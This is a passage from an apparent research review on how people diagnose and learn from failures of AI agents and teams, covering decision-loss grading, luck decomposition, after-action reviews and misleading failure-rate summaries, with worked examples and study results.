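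This shows that a single well-chosen change can often rescue a failed run, at least in a simulation that the software can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis point out that the change need not be at the earliest cause of the failure. The test also didn't involve people diagnosing failures.

An interface for people could show the same comparison, for example "8 of 10 with your edit, 3 of 10 without". If each rerun took ten minutes, those 20 reruns would take more than three hours unless the team could run several at once, so it makes sense to do quicker checks first. The analyst can open the WebSurfer's page, see in a minute that the figures are for the wrong year, and save the reruns for testing whether a new instruction prevents the mistake.

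## Feedback on the quality of each decision

Repeating a failed run tests one suspected decision at a time, but a commander with seven decisions to review would rather have a grade for each. Decision feedback grades each choice by comparing the final score it would be estimated to lead to with the estimates for the other options available at that moment.

### From a final score to a loss for each decision

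The method needs two quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the final score a player can expect from state s. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected final score if the player takes action a in state s. Both depend on how the player acts afterwards. If we assume the best possible play, the value of a state equals the value of the best action available in it.

The chosen action's value minus the best action's value is zero for the best choice and negative for any worse one. The size of this shortfall is the loss from the decision:

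loss(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in state s.

Suppose a short naval game has three decisions and no element of chance, and the commander ends with a score of 3.

| Decision | Expected score before | Expected score after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first decision accounted for 6 of the 7 points lost. The commander would probably blame the second decision if the carrier took most of its damage after it, even though it was the best choice left.

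These losses add up to the whole shortfall, as Shapley shares do, but they depend on the order of events. In the earlier example of bad defence advice in minute two and bad offence advice in minute five, the Shapley shares were 7 and 3. The losses from following the advice are 8 and 2, because the best score still possible after the first mistake was 2. If the team had needed both corrections to win, the first mistake would have lost all 10 points. If either correction had been enough, the first mistake would have lost none and the second all 10, because good advice in minute five could still have saved the game.

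Correcting the first decision alone would have gained fewer points than its loss of 8. The score would have risen only to 6, because the commander would still have made the second mistake.

### Separating a bad decision from bad luck

When chance plays a part, the expected score can fall even after the best possible decision. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets, of whom one wins. Their choices of numbers were equally good, so the difference in their winnings is luck. Pan and Schökopf treat chance events as the moves of an imaginary player called nature, and divide the final score into three parts:

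final score = V(s₀) + Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − expected V(sₜ₊₁)].

The first part is the value of the starting position. The second adds up the effects of the player's decisions, and with best play as the standard each term is the loss with a minus sign. The third adds up the effects of chance, comparing the state that followed each decision with the average of the states that could have followed. (The full version also allows later points to count for less.)

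Suppose a commander can launch two aircraft now, for an expected score of 10 points, or four, for an expected score of 7. A storm is as likely as clear weather, and the weather raises or lowers the expected score by 4 points. No further mistakes or surprises follow.

| Choice and weather | Starting value | Effect of decision | Effect of luck | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, storm | 10 | 0 | −4 | 6 |
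| Four aircraft, clear | 10 | −3 | +4 | 11 |

Decision feedback would show that launching four aircraft lost 3 points and that good weather hid the loss. Someone who saw only the final scores would conclude that launching four was better.

In a team, the calculation must also specify whose decisions it grades. If it grades only the commander's decisions, an adviser's unexpectedly bad advice counts as luck. To measure how much the advice hurt the result, the calculation has to treat the adviser as another player and count the adviser's losses separately.

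### A tutor that grades how people plan

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used the loss formula to teach people to plan. Players moved a spider three steps across a web, gaining or losing virtual money at each step. The amounts were hidden, but players could pay $1 each to reveal them before moving. The amounts were at most $4 at the first step and up to $48 at the last, so the best strategy was to inspect the final locations first.

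The clicks made the players' planning visible, so the program could grade how they looked for information as well as where they moved. It calculated the value of every possible click, and of stopping, by working backwards from the end of the game. After a poor click, the player had to wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the value lost, and a message showed which locations would have been better to inspect. A second group received similar penalties and messages about their first move, and a third group practised without feedback.

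After ten practice rounds, everyone took a test without feedback. Random moves would score 0, and the best possible score is about 100.

| Test after the feedback was removed | Planning feedback | Move feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder game with five steps | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

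Each row is a separate experiment, with roughly 50 to 250 people per group. The first three experiments are good evidence of transfer to similar problems, including after a day's delay. In the first test, people who had received planning feedback began with a final location in 98% of rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups.

The benefit was much smaller for the road trip, where players typed city names into a search engine to find hotel prices. The best strategy was again to check the possible final stops first, but people trained with planning feedback did so only 46% of the time, compared with 39% in the other two groups that had played the spider game. They scored reliably better than people who had practised without feedback, but not reliably better than people who had received move feedback.

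Move feedback did no better than no feedback in the first three tests, but this does not show that grading moves is useless. Players received move feedback only once a round, but planning feedback after every click. The move grade also mixed luck with skill because the program used all the hidden amounts to calculate it. A player who had inspected the web sensibly and chosen the best route on the evidence could still be penalized because an unseen location held a larger prize. A tool that grades a commander's launches should use only what the commander could have known at the time.

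Callaway and colleagues tested the two parts of the planning feedback separately with another 417 people. Those who received both the waiting time and the message scored 87.5, while those who received neither scored 75.8. The waiting time alone (77.7) and the message alone (71.8) made no reliable difference. Only showing people the better choice after each decision may therefore teach them little.

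The method has also been useful outside games. Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*, built a desktop program that gives people feedback on whether they are keeping to their chosen task. Users lose 2.5 points for getting distracted and another 1.3 for every seven seconds they stay distracted, and gain 1 point for returning to work. The points reflect how much each choice helps or hinders the user's goal. In a field experiment lasting several days, participants stayed more focused and reported greater motivation. Neither this program nor the planning tutor involved diagnosing a team's failures.

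### Chess players who review their games

Chess players have had feedback on their decisions for years. On the website Lichess, a player can use the chess program Stockfish to review a finished game. Stockfish estimates how much each move raised or lowered the chance of winning and shows the best alternative.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,251 chess players on Lichess over more than five years. Lichess doesn't record which player requested a review of a game, so they used games against computer opponents, where the human almost certainly made the request. Players reviewed about 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to review losses.

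Overall, players' moves did not become more accurate as they reviewed more games. But each reviewed loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in later accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each reviewed win with a 0.05-point decrease. Ten reviewed losses would correspond to an increase of only half a point, compared with a standard deviation in accuracy of 6.5 points across all the games.

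These figures do not show that reviewing losses caused the improvement. Riedl and Bogert compared each player's games over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent but not of changes in motivation. Someone preparing for a tournament might review more losses and also practise more, and would then improve even if the reviews were useless.

To correct for this, Riedl and Bogert predicted when players would request reviews from whether they had ever used the feature and how many games other people had reviewed that day. They treated requests that these facts did not predict as a sign of motivation and controlled for it, along with a similar correction for losing. The effects of reviewing wins and losses then both fell to about zero. They conclude that motivated players would have improved as much without the reviews.

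This conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the correction works only if the facts used for prediction affect accuracy only through reviews. A player may discover the feature in the same week they start studying seriously. Riedl and Bogert also could not measure how carefully players read the reviews. Their study gives good reason to distrust the apparent benefit of reviewing losses, but it is weaker evidence that reviews teach nothing. Turning the feature off for a random half of new players would give a clearer answer.

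### How seldom human-AI studies offer feedback

Most experiments on people working with AI give them little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only 10 included outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of 30 trials and no practice trials.

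Berger and colleagues measured how much better or worse the person and AI did together than the better of the two did alone. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

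The clearest result is that people given explanations but no feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the team tended to do better, but this estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, so they can make better use of its explanations.

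None of the studies varied whether participants received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed over time, so there is also little evidence about how people learned.

Outcome feedback is also more informative in many of these tasks than it would be for the commander, who gets one final score for seven decisions. Someone who classifies an image and then sees the correct label knows whether that decision was right.

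### When the values are wrong

All these grades depend on the model that estimates the values. Stockfish is a very good model for chess. Riedl and Bogert calculate that Magnus Carlsen at his best would win only 12 games in 1,000 against it. Few other tasks have a comparable model, and if a model's values are wrong, people learn its mistakes.

Suppose a gradual defence is really worth 10 points and an immediate defence 7, but the model estimates 8 and 9 respectively. Commanders who choose the gradual defence then lose 1 point for making the best decision, while those who choose the immediate defence get a perfect grade even though they score 3 points less than they could have. The naval game's DefenseAI might well produce grades like these, since it recommended an immediate defence although a gradual one scored better.

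Random errors in the estimates can also make good choices look like mistakes, because the loss compares each choice with the highest estimate. If five launches are equally good but their estimates differ by chance, four will show a loss. An interface could reduce this problem by reporting only losses that are large compared with the model's usual error.

In an experiment behind Wirzberger and colleagues' program, players' results depended on which values they saw. The 186 players routed an aircraft between six cities, and the most profitable route included a large loss. With only the real profits and losses on screen, players lost a median of 18.75 points per round. When the numbers also included the exact long-term value of each flight, players gained a median of 5. Approximate values helped less. A simple bonus for flying closer to the most profitable city did not reliably help, and it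 made a bad shortcut look better than the best route.

One way to improve a rough model is to play on from each possible action. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (2025) describes a program that plays many games to the end after each legal move, using its imperfect values to choose every later move for both sides. The results come from finished games, but they can still mislead if the program plays some positions badly.

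Imperfect values do less harm when the purpose is to measure someone's average skill. *AIVAT* (2016) uses estimated values to remove much of the luck from poker results. Its corrections average out to zero over many hands, so the estimate of a player's skill remains unbiased even if the values are imprecise. In tests, it needed a tenth as many hands to reach the same statistical certainty. But only the average is guaranteed to be unbiased, so a player who wants to know whether a particular bet was a mistake still depends on the values for that hand.

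A model that is accurate for an expert can also be wrong for a learner. A complicated attack may be worth 10 points if the commander makes every later decision perfectly, but only 2 if the commander plays like a beginner. Feedback that assumes perfect play would recommend the attack to experts and beginners alike. A beginner would get better feedback if the model estimated the values by assuming that someone of similar ability makes the remaining decisions.

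A correct lesson may no longer apply when the situation changes. In another experiment by Callaway and colleagues, people who moved to a new environment kept using the strategy the tutor had taught them, although it was not especially effective there. They seem to have learned the strategy without learning when it works. A commander trained against one kind of enemy could make the same mistake against another.

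If many people learn from the same model, they may also become more alike. Riedl and Bogert found that chess openings on Lichess became less varied after updates to the review feature and more varied after unrelated updates. This could partly reflect players dropping bad openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that professional Go players now leave more connected conflicts unresolved, as strong programs do, although this trend began several years before a program first beat a top player in 2016. Sharing a model is less of a concern when the model is excellent. If a company trained all its commanders with a flawed model, they could all acquire the same weakness and would be unlikely to notice it in each other.

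For a team of language-model agents, even rough values take a long time to estimate. Estimating a success rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 reruns. Comparing two options at each of the analyst's 40 steps would therefore take 8,000 reruns, or about eight weeks of continuous running at ten minutes each. A language model could guess the values instead, but its guesses might be no more reliable than its suggestions of which step was at fault. The analyst could use these guesses to choose two or three decisions to examine, then rerun the team from those steps before accepting that any of the decisions was a mistake.

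## Reviews after a run and summaries over many runs

Few teams have a model good enough to grade every decision, but any team can compare what it meant to do with what it did. This practice is called an after-action review. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the US Army in the mid-1970s. Hospitals, fire services and transport companies have since adopted it, often calling it a "debrief".

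### Four questions after a run

In the Army's version, a leader gathers records of the exercise beforehand, then asks open questions and draws out different people's views. The group agrees on one account of what happened before it discusses what went wrong, and it ends with a plan for next time. After a lost naval game, the four central questions might get these answers:

| Question | Commander's answer |
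|---|---|
| What did we mean to happen? | At least one aircraft would protect the carrier throughout the game. |
| What happened? | DefenseAI recommended three defenders in minute two, and I launched all three. None was still flying after minute four. The enemy hit the carrier in minute six. |
| Why did it happen? | Aircraft last two minutes at most, and I launched them together. |
| What should we change? | Launch defenders one at a time, even when DefenseAI recommends more. |

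The third answer is only a hypothesis. The commander has to name a cause during the review, but the enemy might have hit the carrier even without it, and someone would have to replay the game to find out.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, aimed to improve rather than to judge anyone, discussed specific events, and used more than one source of information. This definition excludes a coach simply explaining the mistake and a person writing a diary alone. An interface that highlights the step at fault is not a debrief either, although a team could discuss the highlighted step in one.

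Knowing the outcome can distort a review. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) cites research in which managers judged past decisions largely by how they had turned out. A commander who thinks this way may condemn a sensible launch after a loss and may not look for mistakes after a win.

Ellis and Davidi tested whether reviewing successes helps, using two companies of Israeli soldiers on a navigation course. After each day's exercises, one company reviewed only its failures, while the other also reviewed its successes. The company that reviewed both improved more at navigation, but with only two companies, some other difference between them could also explain the result. At the start, the soldiers' accounts of their failures contained more concepts and links than their accounts of successes, and this gap gradually closed. However, an account with more concepts and links is not necessarily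 more accurate.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for reviewing a run. It plays synchronised videos from the human's and the AI agent's points of view beside a chat window. A language model answers questions using a time-stamped log of the agents' actions and a document that describes the mission and how each agent makes decisions. In one example, a person sees an AI agent repeating an unnecessary action and asks which part of its decision tree it was in at the time, a question that does not apply to the WebSurfer because it has no decision tree.

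### What the debriefing studies measured

Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, found that people and teams do better after debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli published the first, and Keiser and Arthur published a larger one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021). QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists the outcomes that Keiser and Arthur included.

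| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 46 samples, 2,136 people or teams | 61 studies, 3,499 individuals and 915 teams |
| Average benefit | 0.67 standard deviations | 0.79 standard deviations |
| Outcomes | Task performance, including game scores, personnel records and ratings | Attitudes, knowledge, processes such as teamwork, and task performance |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%, but this seems to be a change in rank, not necessarily a 25% higher score. If performance follows a bell curve, an average team that debriefs would do better than 75% of teams that do not, instead of 50%.

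The benefit was larger in studies with subjective ratings (1.07) than in those with objective measures (0.58). Leaving out three unusually large results reduced the overall average from 0.67 to 0.54. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group showed a similar benefit (0.72). Many studies did not assign participants at random.

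The two analyses suggest different ways to run a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a larger benefit with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), but the second figure comes from only two samples. Keiser and Arthur found that the most effective reviews were led by participants and either focused on the team or had an objective record of events. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with and without aids such as video. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covers 113 reviews from 91 studies and reports that researchers have largely treated the technology as a side issue. Designers therefore have little evidence about which features of a review screen matter.

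Debriefing studies usually measure performance after the review has ended, so the benefit does not depend on keeping an aid on screen. But better performance does not show that people have become better at finding causes, because a team may also improve by communicating better, setting clearer goals or trying harder. The commander could even improve the defence by accident, if he or she held back aircraft for a later attack and then used them to protect the carrier. Keiser and Arthur's knowledge outcomes come closer to measuring diagnosis, but someone can know how a task works without being able to work out why one attempt failed.

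### Reviewing an AI agent's decisions

Dodge and colleagues adapted the review for a person who is judging an AI agent, and called the result AAR/AI. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. The person then goes through the following steps every few decisions:

1. Say what should happen next.
2. Watch the agent and describe what happened.
3. Suggest why it happened, then examine the agent's own explanation.
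4. Say what the agent should have done differently, and whether to trust it with such decisions.

At the end, the person considers what went well and badly overall. The first step records the person's expectations before the outcome can influence them. In two qualitative studies, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the agent's explanations to show that its predictions were wrong.

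*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the process helps people find faults. The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but no training in AI. They watched an agent lose a game in a version of StarCraft II where two players buy troops that march towards each other's bases. The game paused at two decisions, and participants examined a diagram of actions the agent had considered and the results it predicted for each.

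The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would gain two troops of one type in a round, although the enemy's only building for that type could make just one per round. In another, the agent gave one purchase a 0.1% chance of leading to a win and a very similar purchase a chance of more than 99%.

Both groups saw the same diagrams and predicted the agent's next action before seeing it. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 only had to describe what the agent had done, and could search the diagram in any order.

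| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Faults found per problem reported | 0.179 | 0.116 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the last only narrowly (p = .046). Khanna and colleagues report that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio. The average share of faults they found was about three times as high. More than 80% of their reports earned no credit (last row), but not all of these were wrong. People often reported the same fault more than once and got credit only once, and some reports may have described real problems that were not among the ten.

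The AAR/AI group also spent more time on the task, which may explain part of the benefit. Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated some of the faults because people in early trials could rarely find them. The experiment cannot show which of the extra questions, the row-by-row search and the labels helped. People who used labels about the game, the AI or arithmetic found more faults, but this may be because more capable participants wrote better labels.

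Participants looked for errors in the agent's predictions but did not have to say which error lost the game. An analyst who used AAR/AI on a failed report might find several real mistakes without finding the one that caused the failure. The questions and diagrams stayed on screen throughout, so the experiment measured how well participants performed with that help.

### Prompts that change whom people blame

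A review may also ask people to reflect on their own part in a failure. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tested reflection prompts with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. Students answered 24 questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone, and two groups consulted ChatGPT after giving a first answer. One of those two groups then had to state their own reason for their answer, identify which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

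After learning whether their final answer was right, students rated four possible causes of the result from 1 to 7. Ren averaged the ratings for ability and effort into an internal score, I, and those for AI advice and task difficulty into an external score, E. The attribution-bias index is

bias = ½ × [(I − E after right answers) + (E − I after wrong answers)].

Suppose a student rates internal causes 5 and external causes 4 after right answers, then internal causes 4 and external causes 5 after wrong ones. The index is then 1, on a scale from −6 to 6. It averaged 0.42 for students who used ChatGPT without the prompts and 0.21 for those who had them (p = .002).

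The index measures how far people credit themselves for success and blame other things for failure, but not whether they are right to do so. A student who accepts wrong advice and then blames the advice may be right, but this still raises the index. Ren also reports that the prompts reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 62.4% to 39.7%. If so, the AI caused fewer of the prompted students' errors, and they had less reason to blame it.

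The published figures also cannot all be correct. In the ChatGPT group without prompts, the AI was wrong in 33.7% of trials, and students accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, so they accepted wrong advice in 21% of all trials. Their final answers matched the AI's in 59% of trials, so they must have accepted correct advice in about 38%. Even if they found the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice, that would add only 13%, for a maximum of 51% correct, but Ren reports 72.4%. The figures for the group with prompts have the same problem, so the results deserve little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

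The timing of the prompts also limits how far the experiment's results apply to reviews. Students reflected before giving their final answer and got feedback on each question. A commander who reviews a lost game already knows the outcome but gets no feedback on individual decisions.

### Learning where an agent tends to fail

The commander needs evidence from many games, not a review of one, to tell whether DefenseAI usually recommends too many defenders at once. People can learn an adviser's pattern of errors when they get immediate feedback on each choice.

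Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin was right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also get a guaranteed correct answer, but earned nothing for that object. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average:

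0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could discover, such as being wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. A worker who knew this pattern could accept Marvin's advice on all other objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. The correct answers were otherwise random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. Their performance improved as they learned when to trust Marvin, and simple patterns without exceptions were easier to learn.

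Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. They did better if it made only some of the old errors, such as those on small blue squares. But if it made new kinds of errors, they did worse than workers who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients and checks the predictions only for younger ones. The old system makes 50 errors, and the doctor could catch every one if they all concern younger patients. The new system makes only 20, but the doctor will miss them all if they all concern elderly patients.

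The analyst has a harder task than Marvin's users, who saw the result of each choice immediately and could see the features that predicted an error. The analyst sees a report after 40 steps and may not know that the WebSurfer tends to fail on pages with several years of prices. A summary that groups checked results from many runs by type of page could show this.

### How a failure rate can mislead

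A simpler summary would give each agent one failure rate, but this can make the better agent look worse. Suppose two agents each handle 100 tasks:

| | Agent A failed | Agent B failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Hard tasks | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All tasks | 46 of 100 (46%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Agent A has a lower failure rate on both kinds of task but nearly twice the failure rate overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens because an overall rate gives more weight to the kind of task that the agent handles most often:

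- **Agent A:** 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%
- **Agent B:** 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%

If these rates held, an analyst who replaced A with B because of the overall figures would raise expected failures from 70 to 80 in 200 similar tasks. Replacing B with A instead would reduce them to 60.

This can easily happen, because a sensible Orchestrator would send the hardest tasks to the best agent. Similarly, XAgen's success-rate rings could make an agent look less reliable just because a user has started giving it harder work. Error counts can also mislead. The Team Lead's count in the X-ray sessions could do so, because the Team Lead also wrote most of the messages.

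To avoid this mistake, a summary should show how many tasks of each kind each agent attempted and how many it failed. Any overall comparison should use the same mix of tasks for both agents. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A would fail 30% of the time and B 40%.

The summary should also show how uncertain each rate is. A did only ten easy tasks, so its true failure rate on them could plausibly be from about 2% to 40%, while B's could be from 13% to 29%. The analyst therefore has good reason not to replace A, but not enough evidence to be sure that A is better. Giving both agents the same tasks would make the comparison fairer.

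Sometimes the records allow no fair comparison. In the naval experiment, the poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games, so a table of average scores could make them look better than the fully trained ones. Separating the games by difficulty would not solve this, because no difficulty level had both kinds of adviser. The summary should leave the missing combinations blank instead of estimating them.

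A summary that groups tasks by difficulty should use ratings made before the run, because calling a task hard after an agent fails at it makes the agent look better than it is. Grouping runs by something the agent affects can also hide its faults. If agent A's mistakes make runs longer, comparing it with agent B only on long runs would leave out much of the harm A does. If an agent changes, the summary should start a new count, since the old record may be of little use in predicting where the new version will fail.

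Finally, the summary has to define what counts as a failure. If it counts every wrong output, a failure is recorded for the Coder whenever the WebSurfer gives it the wrong prices. If it counts each failure only against the agent that caused it, the failure rates are accurate only if the diagnoses are correct, and automatic attribution is still often wrong. The analyst should be able to open the runs behind each number and check a few before changing an agent.
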